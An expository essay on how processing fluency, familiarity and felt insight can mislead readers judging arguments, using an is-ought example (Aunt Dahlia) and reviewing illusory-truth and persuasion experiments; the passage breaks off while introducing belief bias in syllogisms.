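# Processing fluency and felt insight as misleading signals when evaluating arguments

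## What a reader relies on when judging an argument

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person reads, recalls or thinks through something. Psychologists study it as a source of metacognitive feelings, or feelings about one's own thinking, such as confidence, familiarity or the sense of having understood. Felt insight, the "aha" experience in which an idea arrives suddenly with pleasure and certainty, is another such feeling. People rely on these feelings when they judge arguments, as well as when they decide whether to believe a statement or keep working at a problem. The feelings are often useful but sometimes misleading, since a false statement can be easy to read and a bad argument can produce an "aha" experience. Aristotle described a similar mistake in a passage that opens the textbook chapter *Fallacies*. He compared sham reasoning to people who owe their looks to embellishment,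 and wrote that inexperienced people, who see such things from a distance, often mistake the embellishment for the real thing.

### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

Many philosophers since David Hume have held that nobody can derive a claim about what ought to be the case from claims about what is the case. Claims about what ought to be are called normative, and claims about how things are, descriptive. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, include an argument that claims to cross this gap. Slightly reworded, it runs:

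1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Lines 1 and 2 are the premises, the statements an argument starts from. The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true. Its author adds that both premises are descriptive, because one is about what a person believes and the other about whether her beliefs are true. If that is right, the author has derived an "ought" from two "is" statements.

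According to one critique in the dataset, the argument is valid but does not cross the is-ought gap, because premise 1 already contains an "ought".

This objection is easy to like. It is under thirty words long, and the word it points to is on the page. It also fits an old idea about logic, which Nelson (2007), in *More Bad News for the Logical Autonomy of Ethics*, quotes as "You don't get out what you haven't put in." Line 3 contains an "ought", so by that idea an earlier line must contain one too, and line 1 does. To a reader who suspected a trick from the start, this seems to be it.

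The objection still fails, because premise 1 reports only that Aunt Dahlia holds a belief, which one could find out by asking her. It does not assert that the belief is true. A geographer can accept the sentence "Aunt Dahlia believes that the earth is flat" without thinking that the earth is flat. Similarly, someone who thinks that Bertie owes Madeline nothing can accept premise 1, and so can someone who thinks that nobody has any moral obligations.

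A sentence can contain a normative word without being normative, so the presence of such a word can mislead a reader. Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, gives the example "Shoplifting is permissible, or it is not", which contains a moral word but rules out no moral view. He uses a better test, which pairs a possible world *w* (a complete way the descriptive facts could be) with a norm *n* (a complete plan for what to do). A sentence is non-normative if, whenever it is true at *w* with one norm, it is true at *w* with every norm.

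By this test, premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument is descriptive, because in any world where she holds the belief, it is true whichever norm one pairs with that world. In a world where this is her only moral belief and all her other beliefs are true, premise 2 is true under a norm that requires Bertie to marry Madeline and false under a norm that lets him stay single. The descriptive facts are the same in both cases, so the "ought" enters through premise 2. Singer also proves that a valid argument from consistent, non-normative premises cannot reach a conclusion with normative consequences for the situations those premises describe. The Aunt Dahlia argument is valid and does reach such a conclusion, so at least one premise other than premise 1 must be normative.

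Another critique in the dataset reaches the same conclusion without the apparatus. It argues that the argument works only if premise 2 implies that whenever Aunt Dahlia believes we ought to do something, we ought to do it. That is quite a bold normative claim, but it is easy to miss because the sentence that implies it contains no moral word.

Philosophers still disagree about the is-ought gap, but the verdict on the first critique does not seem to depend on that dispute. Maitzen (1998), in *Closing the 'Is-Ought' Gap*, discusses an argument of the same form that Toomas Karmo published in 1988. Its premises are that everything Alfie says is true and that Alfie says everyone ought to be sincere. Karmo, who defends the gap, concedes that the report of what Alfie says is non-ethical. He places the ethical commitment in the other premise: if Alfie has made ethical claims, anyone who accepts that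 everything he says is true has accepted those claims too, knowingly or not. Maitzen thinks an "ought" can be soundly derived from an "is", and he attacks Karmo's way of sorting sentences into ethical and non-ethical. But he builds his case on a different derivation and does not dispute that the report is non-ethical.

Three of the dataset's expert raters scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on several dimensions. Claude Opus 4, a language model Anthropic released in 2025, also scored the first critique.

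| Dimension | Critique of premise 1, three experts | Critique of premise 1, Claude Opus 4 | Critique of premise 2, three experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality (does the attack aim at something the argument needs?) | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength (does the attack succeed?) | 0, 0, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness (how much of the critique is true?) | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
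| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

The experts found the bad critique perfectly clear, and one found it a little clearer than the good one. It also aims at the right target, since the argument would collapse if premise 1 were normative. Its clarity and aim would therefore not have warned a reader that it was bad. The two critiques differ only in whether the attack succeeds, which a reader has to check separately.

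Opus 4 came close to taking that step but did not. Its written reasoning includes the fact that premise 1 describes what someone believes, which defeats the critique. This is followed immediately by the claim that the premise "smuggles in normative content", and the response ends with praise for a "focused, devastating critique". Cooper and colleagues count this among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset and call it fairly typical, in that the model reached a wrong conclusion without much thinking. Whether or not the model felt anything, the response is useful here because it records, line by line, steps to the wrong verdict that a person could also follow. It is weak evidence about current systems because Opus 4 is an old model. Later work such as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tests newer models on a dataset of the same design.

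### Checking, and what readers use in its place

Checking an argument means testing its premises and steps with procedures that could count against it. Putting the flat earth into premise 1 checked the critique in this way. The test would have supported the critique if premise 1 had read "Aunt Dahlia *knows* that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline". People can only know what is true, so anyone who denied the obligation would have had to reject that premise, and the objection that it already contains an "ought" would have been correct. Rereading the critique and finding it just as convincing does not check it, because the result doesn't depend on whether the premise asserts the obligation or only reports someone's view of it.

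A check also has to bear on the point at issue. The Aunt Dahlia argument is valid but probably unsound, since it is hard to believe that any real person has only true beliefs. Its unsoundness is beside the point, because its author wanted to show that descriptive premises can yield a moral conclusion. A reader who stopped at "premise 2 is false" would have refuted the argument but missed what was wrong with the author's claim.

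Even careful readers cannot check everything. In their rubric, Cooper and colleagues instruct raters to verify logical claims as far as is practical rather than go by their best guess, but let them enter how likely they think an empirical claim is where verification is difficult. Even with these allowances, raters took 5 to 15 minutes on average to assess a short argument and its critique. Someone reading a chapter of moral philosophy on a train meets dozens of such claims and spends only a few seconds on most of them.

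When readers do not check a step, they rely largely on whether the argument feels right, and "feels right" can describe at least three different feelings.

Ease of reading is the feeling that goes with fluent processing. It depends on the content, but also on unrelated things such as sentence length and whether the reader has seen a phrase before. It differs from clarity as the rubric defines it, which is how well a reader can eventually work out what a text means. The rubric's example is a dense but rigorous proof, which may be hard to follow at first but would still generally score 1.

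The sense of understanding is the feeling of having grasped something, whether or not one has. It doesn't require ease, since it can follow a slow and difficult read, or agreement, since a reader can feel that they understand an argument perfectly and still reject it. In the Aunt Dahlia case, it would be the feeling of seeing *why* the argument fails. Somebody persuaded by the first critique could feel this strongly and be right that the argument fails but wrong about why. That mistake is hard to detect because the reader's conclusion is correct.

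Felt insight happens at a particular moment, is pleasant, and brings a feeling of certainty. It often follows a period of being stuck rather than one of ease. The Aunt Dahlia argument is well suited to producing one, because a reader can sense a trick for some time before being able to locate it, and "there was an 'ought' in premise 1 all along" then feels like the solution. That would be a false insight, meaning a felt insight attached to a wrong answer.

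The three can occur together, and a short, neat objection may well produce all of them. But they have different causes, so evidence about one does not automatically apply to another. For example, an experiment that prints statements in a faint typeface to make them harder to read provides evidence about ease, but little about how far to trust an idea that came in the shower after a week of failure.

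Suppose a reader has finished an argument, has checked little or none of it, and has a feeling of fluency or insight. How much should that feeling raise their confidence that the argument works? A deductive argument works if it is sound and shows what its author says it shows. A looser argument works if its premises are true and support the conclusion about as much as the author claims. The answer depends on how often the feeling accompanies arguments that work compared with how often it accompanies arguments that do not, a comparison that probability theory can express exactly. Examples of bad arguments that felt good do not answer the question, because a signal can sometimes be wrong and still be useful.

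### Why philosophy gives these feelings little correction

When a feeling about one's own thinking becomes trustworthy, it does so because the person has repeatedly found out whether it was right. People who feel sure they remember a name usually learn soon whether they had it right, and over many cases the feeling can come to predict success. Programmers get similar feedback when they run a program that felt correct and see whether it crashes.

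Philosophical argument supplies very little of this. Cooper and colleagues call questions "conceptual" if people can advance them by debating arguments but have no realistically accessible true answer and no widely accepted method of reaching one. Their main examples are ethics, free will and consciousness, and they note that few of the large debates in philosophy have been settled. No later event will show a reader that they were wrong about premise 1, since whether Bertie marries Madeline has no bearing on it.

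What correction there is comes from other people's arguments, and it can be very slow. The is-ought gap is itself a case. Its simplest version says that no normative conclusion follows validly from non-normative premises, and Singer describes this formulation as a staple of introductory philosophy classes. It is false. Arthur Prior showed as much in 1960, more than two centuries after Hume, with examples along these lines:

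- The English commonly drink tea.
- Therefore, either the English commonly drink tea or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The inference is valid, since an "either … or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. Pigden (2025), in *Barriers to Entailment*, sets out the resulting dilemma. If the conclusion is a moral claim, then a moral claim has followed from a non-moral premise. If it is not, it can itself serve as a non-moral premise. Combined with the premise that the English do *not* commonly drink tea, it then entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is a moral claim. Philosophers have since repaired the principle by restricting it. Pigden, who proposed one of the repairs, reports that several restricted versions now have proofs, including one in Gillian Russell's 2023 book, which he is reviewing. Which restriction best captures what Hume meant is still disputed.

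The simple version of the principle feels convincing because it is short and familiar, and because it seems to explain why moralists so often look as if they are cheating. It took a counterexample to show that it was false. This was a favourable case, because the principle is close enough to formal logic for a counterexample to be decisive and for a repaired version to be proved. Most arguments in ethics or the philosophy of mind allow neither a decisive counterexample nor a proof.

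Philosophers cannot set all feelings aside when judging an argument, because some of them are part of the evidence. One argument in the dataset holds that poverty does not reduce anybody's freedom, because only active interference by other people can do that. A critique compares a person born without legs with a person whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call only the second of them unfree to walk. Four experts gave this critique overall scores of 0.35, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78, and Cooper and colleagues trace the disagreement to how compelling each rater found the comparison. The rubric requires raters to weigh their own intuitions together with a guess at what most people would find intuitive. But an intuition about the two people's freedom is different from a feeling that the critique works, and a reader can easily mistake that feeling for the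 intuition, particularly when the example is vivid and no outcome will ever show which one the reader had.

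## How ease of reading makes statements seem true

Ease of reading is simpler to study than the other feelings a reader can have about an argument, because an experimenter can make a sentence easier to read without changing what it claims. If people then rate the easier version as truer, its content cannot be the reason. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments of roughly this kind since the 1970s, mostly with single sentences of trivia.

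### Where ease comes from

Schwarz (2018), in *Of fluency, beauty, and truth*, distinguishes two kinds of processing fluency. Perceptual fluency is the ease of making out the words, and conceptual fluency is the ease of grasping what they mean and fitting it to what one already knows. Typeface, handwriting, a speaker's accent and the contrast between text and background all affect perceptual fluency. Conceptual fluency depends on how complex a message is, how well it fits its context and how much the reader knows about the subject. Having seen or heard a sentence before increases both. Through priming, people also take in a sentence more quickly when they have recently come across a related word or idea.

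People notice how easy a text is to read much more readily than they notice why. In one of Schwarz's examples, people who read the instructions for an exercise routine in a hard-to-read typeface expected the exercise to be demanding. Similarly, a text may be hard to follow because the reader is tired, the light is poor or the arguments are incoherent, and only the last is a fault in the text.

Schwarz lists five things people consider when they evaluate a claim: whether it fits with what they know, whether it is internally consistent, whether evidence supports it, whether other people accept it and whether it comes from a credible source. They can check each of these, which takes effort, or they can go by how easy the claim is to process. Coherent and familiar material tends to be easier to process, so this shortcut sometimes gives the right answer.

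Felt ease is difficult to measure, so researchers usually time people's responses instead. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, describe the relation between speed and felt ease as "far from perfect". In an experiment by Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom, people who had read "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" then responded faster to "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi", but believed it less. If ease were just speed, and ease made things seem true, they should have believed it more. Vogel, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye*, reply that response times mix the time needed to see the words with the time needed to understand them, and so missed the kind of ease that matters for truth. They may be right, but a kind of ease that nobody has measured could explain almost any result.

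### Repetition, contrast and rhyme

*Frequency and the conference of referential validity* (Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino, 1977) started this research. Participants rated their confidence in 60 plausible statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, which few college students would have known to be true or false. A true one said that in Malaya the wife of a man jailed for drunkenness goes to jail with him, and a false one said that only technically advanced societies have divorce. Participants came back twice, at intervals of two weeks. Some statements appeared in every session and others only once. For true and false statements alike, ratings rose for those that were repeated and stayed flat for the others. Psychologists now use the term "illusory truth effect" for the tendency to rate a statement as truer after meeting it before.

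When a statement is repeated, however, participants may also remember seeing it and count that as a reason to believe it. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, avoided this problem by showing each statement once and varying only the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read against white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants called the harder statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones true significantly more often than chance.

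The effect of colour was very small, at about *d* = 0.13. (*d* is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.) The effect may also be fragile. In *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*, Schmidt and Heck (2026) call the effect of repetition very robust but the results for visual contrast mixed.

Vogel and colleagues tested familiar content and visual contrast in the same experiments. Participants first read trivia statements and rated how interesting they were. Later they saw paraphrases of those statements mixed with new ones, in high or low contrast. Because the wording had changed, only the content was familiar. On a six-point scale of truth, participants rated familiar content 0.43 points higher than new content in one experiment and 0.82 points higher in another. High contrast raised ratings by only 0.10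 and 0.24 points. When participants instead rated how pretty the statements looked, high contrast raised ratings by 1.00 and 1.28 points, and familiar content added little or nothing. So people seem to distinguish between kinds of ease to some extent, and to give more weight to the kind that suits the question. This suggests that a clean layout affects how true an argument seems much less than having met its ideas before.

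Rhyme can also make a statement easier to process. In 2000 Matthew McGlone and Jessica Tofighbakhsh published *Birds of a feather flock conjointly*, a title that removes the rhyme from a familiar saying but keeps its meaning. Vogel and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that rhyming aphorisms seem truer than non-rhyming ones. This is closer to reading an essay than the work on coloured text is, because the effect comes from the wording. But rhyme has received far less attention than repetition, and the result has more than one explanation. A rhyming line sounds like a proverb, and people may trust it because they assume that generations of others have found it true. The rhyme finding alone is therefore limited evidence that ease of reading makes statements seem true.

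### How large the effect is, and whether knowledge protects people

The best evidence on the size of the effect concerns repetition. In *The truth about the truth*, Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies of how repetition affects whether statements seem true. The effect was *d* = 0.39 when they compared ratings of the same statement at the first and second encounter, and about 0.5 when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same test.

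*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies in this literature tend to report large effects, a common sign that some disappointing results were not published. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated a small effect that was still well above zero (*g* = 0.37, 95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44), where *g* is a measure of effect size similar to *d*.

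They found that the effect of repetition was 0.46 for true statements and 0.33 for false ones, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Repetition raises belief in both, so it does little to help people tell them apart. The effect also varied with what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 if they simply read it and 0.42 if they did some unrelated task with it, but only 0.10 if they had to judge whether it was true. Judging truth at the outset may well have brought relevant knowledge to mind, or some people may have remembered their first answer and given it again.

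One would hope that people who know the right answer are safe from all this. Lisa Fazio and colleagues tested that hope in 2015 by comparing two simple models of what happens when someone judges a statement. Both models use three probabilities:

- *K*, the probability that the person retrieves the right answer from memory
- *F*, the probability that they go by ease and answer "true"
- *G*, the probability that they guess "true" when they have nothing else to go on

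In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory first and rely on ease only if the search fails. They call a false statement true with probability (1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*]. In the fluency-first model, people search their memory only if they do not rely on ease, and the probability is *F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose that people know the answer 60% of the time and otherwise guess evenly (*K* = 0.6, *G* = 0.5), and that *F* is 0 for new statements and 0.2 for repeated ones. Both models then predict that people will accept 20% of new falsehoods. For repeated falsehoods, the knowledge-first model predicts 24% and the fluency-first model 36%. In the fluency-first model, people sometimes accept a falsehood even though they know the correct answer, because they never search their memory for it.

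Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data and the knowledge-first model did not. Schmidt and Heck tested the models again in three experiments with 170, 208 and 240 participants. The fluency-first model fitted well each time, while the original knowledge-first model failed in the two larger experiments. However, they could not rule out a revised knowledge-first model in which people know more about true statements than about false ones. They also found that telling participants to expect more true statements changed *F*, which should not happen if *F* measures only reliance on ease. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) instead supports the knowledge-first model, which the data favoured in its two new experiments with 324 participants.

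So it is unclear how well knowledge protects people. But this dispute matters less for philosophy, because the models disagree only about people who have an answer stored in memory. If nobody knows the answer, *K* is 0, and both formulas reduce to *F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*. A reader who wonders whether free will is compatible with determinism has no stored answer, so on either model ease can sway their judgment unless they find something else to go by.

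### Why ease would feel like truth

The oldest explanation is misplaced familiarity. A repeated statement feels familiar, and people take this as a sign that they learned it outside the laboratory. This fits the repetition experiments well. It may also fit the colour experiment, even though Reber and Schwarz repeated nothing. Schwarz notes that people also "recognise" things they have never seen if those things are easy to make out, so clear print could produce a false sense of familiarity too.

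Another explanation is that easy processing is mildly pleasant, and people might treat the pleasant feeling as a sign of truth. Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues tested this with invented statements in cheerful and gloomy versions. For example, one statement gave the number of people who succeed in climbing a certain mountain each year, or the number who die trying. The better a statement made participants feel, the truer they rated it, but the average correlation was only 0.07. In two further experiments, repetition made statements seem truer, as usual, and it made no difference whether the statements were cheerful or gloomy.

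This is evidence against the pleasure account but doesn't refute it, because enjoying good news about climbers is different from enjoying a sentence that reads smoothly. Some evidence also supports the account. *The face of illusory truth* (Stump, Wüstenberg and colleagues, 2025) recorded the facial reactions of 75 participants and found that affective reactions to repeated statements predicted whether people judged them true. *When Fluency Signals Truth* (Scholl, Greifeneder and Bless, 2014) cites an experiment in which a bad mood removed the effect of ease on judged truth.

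Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, proposed instead that people learn the link between ease and truth. On this account, true statements are repeated more than false ones, so people find over a lifetime that what is easy to process is usually true. They then use ease as a cue to truth, much as they use converging lines on paper as a cue to depth. If the link comes from experience, different experience should be able to reverse it, and Unkelbach set out to do that.

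Participants first judged very easy statements, such as "A day has 24 h" and "Gold is lighter than Aluminum", and learned after each one whether they were right. For one group, the true statements appeared in high contrast and the false ones in low contrast. For the other group, this was reversed, so the easy-to-read statements were always false. Then everyone judged a mixture of repeated and new statements, all in the same contrast. The first group showed the usual effect and tended to call repeated statements true, while the group that had learned to associate legibility with falsehood tended to call them false.

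The participants had learned a rule about colour and applied it to repetition, which was not part of their training. This fits the view that colour and repetition produce a similar feeling of ease, and that people have to learn what the feeling means. It is hard to explain if people naturally take ease as a sign of truth. But the experiment shows only that people can learn a new meaning for that feeling in a single session, not that they learned the original one in the same way.

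Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2015) later found the reversal harder to produce when they trained people with repetition instead of colour. When the test varied both at once, participants applied the reversed rule to colour but still treated repetition as a sign of truth. Scholl and colleagues found that people relied on ease more when feedback had shown it to be a good guide than when feedback had shown it to be misleading. Readers of philosophy get little feedback, so if the learning account is right, they probably bring to an argument whatever link between ease and truth they learned from everyday facts.

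The learning account also depends on true statements being easier to process than false ones, which researchers long assumed without testing. Five experiments with 712 participants in total have since tested it. People found statements they knew to be true easier to read than those they knew to be false. They also found correct sums easier to read, and easier to listen to, than incorrect ones. But when they did not know whether a statement was true, true statements were no easier to read than false ones, so a statement's actual truth made no difference beyond what people already believed.

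Ease of reading is a poor guide to whether a new claim is true. Someone who finds a sentence easy to read *because* they already believe it learns nothing from the ease about whether the belief is correct. Ease may also be faintly related to truth, since true statements probably fit a little better with other things people have read. In one of the experiments by Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues, participants called true statements "true" 64% of the time and false ones 60% of the time, although earlier tests had shown that most people did not know the answers. In the same experiment, they called repeated statements "true" 70% of the time and new ones 54%, so seeing a statement once before, for three and a half seconds, had about four times as much effect as the statement being true.

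### When repetition makes a statement seem fake

If people learn how to interpret ease, they could interpret it differently in different settings. Corneille, Mierop and Unkelbach (2020), in *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information*, reasoned that people know fake news spreads widely on social media, and so might take ease as a sign of fakeness there. They asked participants whether statements had been used as fake news on social media. In a further experiment, they asked some participants whether each statement was true and others whether it was false. The table compares three accounts with the results, which are given as the share of "yes" answers for new statements and then for repeated ones.

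| | "Is it true?" | "Is it false?" | "Has it been used as fake news?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease is pleasant, which favours positive answers | Rises | Falls or stays level | Falls or stays level |
| Ease strengthens any answer | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| People learn what ease means in each setting | Rises | Falls or stays level | Rises |
| Result | 51% → 69% | 48% → 40% | 42% → 52% and, in a larger repeat, 41% → 56% |

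Only the learning account fits all three columns. The fake-news result is less paradoxical than it looks, though, because the question is partly about whether a statement has circulated, and someone who finds a statement familiar has some reason to think it has, even if they doubt it is true. The falsehood result seems more informative, because repetition made people less willing to call a statement false. This rules out the idea that ease simply makes them say "yes".

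### From trivia to arguments

*A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* (Henderson, Westwood and Simons, 2021) found 181 eligible studies, most of which repeated trivia statements word for word within a single session. Participants generally did not know whether the statements were true and had no way to work it out. This isolates the effect of ease well, but it means that the experiments mostly measure how ease affects judgments that would otherwise be guesses. Vogel and colleagues suspect that some of the effects would shrink if people had better cues. The effect is smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for standard trivia (0.41), perhaps because people are warier of headlines.

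An argument gives its reader more information than a single statement does, but also more to judge. Someone who reads "Osorno is in Chile" has one claim to accept or reject, while a reader of the Aunt Dahlia argument has to decide whether line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and whether the argument does what its author says it does. A person could rate each line separately, whether or not fluency affected the ratings, and never consider how the lines are related. A few studies have used opinions or claims like those in arguments, but rating such a claim as true is different from following a chain of reasoning and finding the step that fails.

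Results from mixed lists may also not apply to continuous prose. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, a 2026 guide to the data in this field, earlier work found that the effect appears reliably only when people see easy and difficult statements together, so that the easy ones stand out. A well-edited essay is easy to read throughout. Ye and colleagues found only five results from studies that showed each participant just one kind of statement. Their estimate for these was 0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.61, which is compatible with either no effect or a larger one than usual.

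## Whether ease of reading tracks the quality of an argument

Repetition makes trivia statements more believable whether they are true or false, but arguments could be different. Readers can often see that an argument is bad, and might then discount how easy it was to read. Good arguments may also be easier to process because they are good, since a conclusion that follows from its premises should fit them better than one that does not. To test whether content limits the effect of ease, psychologists have mainly repeated persuasive arguments. To test whether validity itself is easy to process, they have mostly used syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion.

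### Repeating weak and strong arguments

*The Impact of Repetition-Induced Familiarity on Agreement With Weak and Strong Arguments* (Moons, Mackie and Garcia-Marques, 2009) reports three experiments with students in California. The students read arguments for introducing comprehensive exams, an idea chosen because students tend to dislike it. Some of the arguments were strong and others weak. In persuasion research, an argument is strong if it produces favourable thoughts when people consider its content and weak if it produces unfavourable ones, so a strong argument need not be sound. Moons and colleagues confirmed with a pilot group that their arguments differed in this way.

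In the first experiment, half of the 39 participants read that their own university was considering the exams and that the decision would affect them. The others read that a distant university was considering the exams, so they had nothing at stake. Each participant saw either four weak or four strong arguments for six seconds each, mixed with other arguments on the same topic. Immediately afterwards, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with those four arguments and with four new ones of the same quality.

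Participants with nothing at stake agreed more with repeated arguments than with new ones (4.57 versus 3.78), and the increase was similar for weak and strong arguments. Participants with a stake also agreed more with strong arguments they had seen before (5.17 versus 4.32), but repetition did not increase their agreement with weak ones (3.20 versus 3.34). So readers who care about an issue seem to pay attention in a way that gives them some protection against being swayed by repeated weak arguments.

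Even the participants who had no reason to care rated strong arguments 1.67 points above weak ones, about twice the 0.79 points that repetition added. Ease swayed them, but it was far from the only influence on their ratings.

### Separating content from familiarity

An agreement rating mixes together what a reader thinks of the content and how familiar the argument feels. In their second experiment, with 52 students, Moons and colleagues tried to pull these apart using a method from memory research called process dissociation. It needs two probabilities:

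- *C*, the probability that content settles the reader's answer, so that they accept a strong argument and reject a weak one
- *A*, the probability that they agree anyway when content does not settle it

The chance that someone accepts a strong argument is then *C* + (1 − *C*) × *A*, and the chance for a weak one is (1 − *C*) × *A*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *C*. For example, a reader who accepts 70% of the strong arguments and 38% of the weak ones has a *C* of 0.32. Dividing 0.38 by 1 − *C*, which is 0.68, gives an *A* of about 0.56.

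Having a stake increased *C* from 0.16 to 0.32, and repetition increased *A* from 0.56 to 0.67. Neither had a reliable effect on the other measure. Moons and colleagues conclude that familiarity automatically pushes people towards agreement, however carefully they read.

These estimates don't fit well with the headline result. If repetition changes only *A*, it raises acceptance of weak and strong arguments by the same amount. With the figures above, that is about 7 percentage points for readers with a stake and 9 for readers without one. On these equations, having a stake slightly weakens the effect of repetition for both strong and weak arguments, rather than eliminating it for weak ones. The average ratings among students with a stake did repeat the earlier pattern, with agreement on a six-point scale rising from 3.85 to 4.15 for strong arguments and only from 3.11 to 3.21 for weak ones.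 But the difference between those two increases fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.07).

*A* also reflects more than familiarity. It was 0.56 even for arguments nobody had seen before, so it must include any general willingness to agree.

Scoring students against the pilot group's verdicts could make a careful reader who disagreed with the group look careless. In the third experiment, with 83 students, Moons and colleagues therefore used each student's own verdicts as the standard. Students agreed or disagreed with 60 arguments, waited a minute and went through them again. Half gave a fresh verdict and half tried to recall their earlier one, which made no difference to the results. On the second pass, students with nothing at stake favoured 28% of the arguments they had at first rejected, compared with 17% for students with a stake.

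This is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone saw every argument twice, with no new arguments for comparison. The students with nothing at stake also later rejected 22% of the arguments they had at first accepted. Much of the change may therefore have come from inattentive students wavering, and only the excess of upward changes over downward ones suggests an effect of familiarity.

Both experiments suggest that careful reading reduces the effect of familiarity but doesn't remove it. Moons and colleagues estimated *C* and *A* from half of each student's answers and used them to predict the other half. Among students with a low *C*, those with a higher *A* agreed much more with weak arguments (standardised slopes of 0.83 and 0.65 in the two experiments, where 0 would mean no relation). Among students with a high *C*, the slopes were 0.26 and 0.29, and only the second was statistically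 reliable.

### Earlier experiments that disagree

Older studies of repeated messages had reached opposite conclusions. In 1989 John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded case for comprehensive exams, supposedly to have them judge the sound quality. A strong version persuaded students only slightly more than a weak one after one hearing, but clearly more after three, so repetition seemed to help them judge the argument better.

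Garcia-Marques and Mackie (2001), in *The Feeling of Familiarity as a Regulator of Persuasive Processing*, found instead that familiarity with a message made students less sensitive to the strength of its arguments. In their second experiment, with about 190 students, some heard a message against government controls on acid rain as background noise while they concentrated on reading something else. Everyone then read a strong or weak version of the message. Students who had not heard it before were more persuaded by the strong version. Having heard it before made the weak version more persuasive, so that it worked as well as the strong one.

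| | Weak arguments, new → repeated | Strong arguments, new → repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia-Marques and Mackie, issue of modest interest (0 to 10) | 3.57 → 4.45 | 4.51 → 4.47 |
| Moons and colleagues, experiment 1, readers with a stake (1 to 7) | 3.34 → 3.20 | 4.32 → 5.17 |
| Moons and colleagues, experiment 2, readers with a stake (1 to 6) | 3.11 → 3.21 | 3.85 → 4.15 |

Garcia-Marques and Mackie think that familiarity makes people more inclined to agree. They think it also signals to readers that they already know what they are dealing with and can stop reading closely. This would be worse for readers than the inclination to agree alone, because it would weaken the scrutiny that could correct that inclination.

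Claypool, Mackie and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Personal Relevance and Repetition on Persuasive Processing*, suspected that the two results differed because students care more about their own exams than about acid rain. They played the exam message to 85 students, either once or three times. Some believed a faculty committee had prepared it for possible broadcast at their university, and others believed high school pupils had made it for a psychology experiment. When the message seemed important, students distinguished weak arguments from strong ones only after three hearings. When it seemed unimportant, they did so after one hearing but not after three.

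A second experiment, using the background-noise method with 63 students, supported only part of this. Repetition again made students with little at stake worse at telling weak arguments from strong ones. Students with a stake could tell them apart whether or not they had heard the message before, and repetition did not reliably improve their judgment. Claypool and colleagues also found that, among the roughly eighteen students with little at stake who read the weak version, those who found it more familiar were more persuaded by it.

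These results best fit a pattern in which repetition helps bad arguments when people don't much care, and helps them less, or not at all, when people do. But the samples are very small, with about ten students for each combination of stake and argument quality in the first experiment by Moons and colleagues, and about eleven per group in the one by Claypool and colleagues. Moons and colleagues' key result, that the effect of repetition depends on both stake and quality, only narrowly passed the conventional threshold for statistical significance in each of their first two experiments. Results like this often shrink or vanish when someone repeats the study with more people, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

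Repetition is also an imperfect stand-in for ease, because hearing an argument again makes it more familiar but also gives the listener another chance to think about it. Cacioppo and Petty explained their result this way, and the extra thinking is probably why the students in Claypool and colleagues' first experiment judged an important message better after three hearings. By the third reading of a difficult philosophy chapter, someone may understand the argument better and also find it more convincing than it deserves. It would be hard for them to tell how much of their new confidence comes from understanding and how much from familiarity.

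A larger problem for applying this research to philosophy is that the experiments count an argument as weak only if students see through it after a few seconds of thought. A bad argument that survived those few seconds would count as strong. The mistaken critique that premise 1 of the Aunt Dahlia argument already contains an "ought" might well have done so, since it is clear, brief and aimed at the right target. If it behaved like the other strong arguments, attentive readers would agree with it *more* the second time they encountered it. The bad arguments that matter most in philosophy tend to have flaws that attention doesn't reveal, so attention doesn't protect readers from them.

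### Belief bias

A reader might sense that a conclusion doesn't follow from its premises without being able to explain why. This is hard to study with arguments about exams, because nobody can prove that an argument for an exam is a good one. Syllogisms are better suited because their validity can be proved.

They also show how badly people can go wrong. Singmann, Klauer and Kellen (2014), in *Intuitive Logic Revisited*, give this example, in which "vons" is a made-up word:

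1. No ice creams are vons.
2. Some vons are hot.
3. So some ice creams are not hot.

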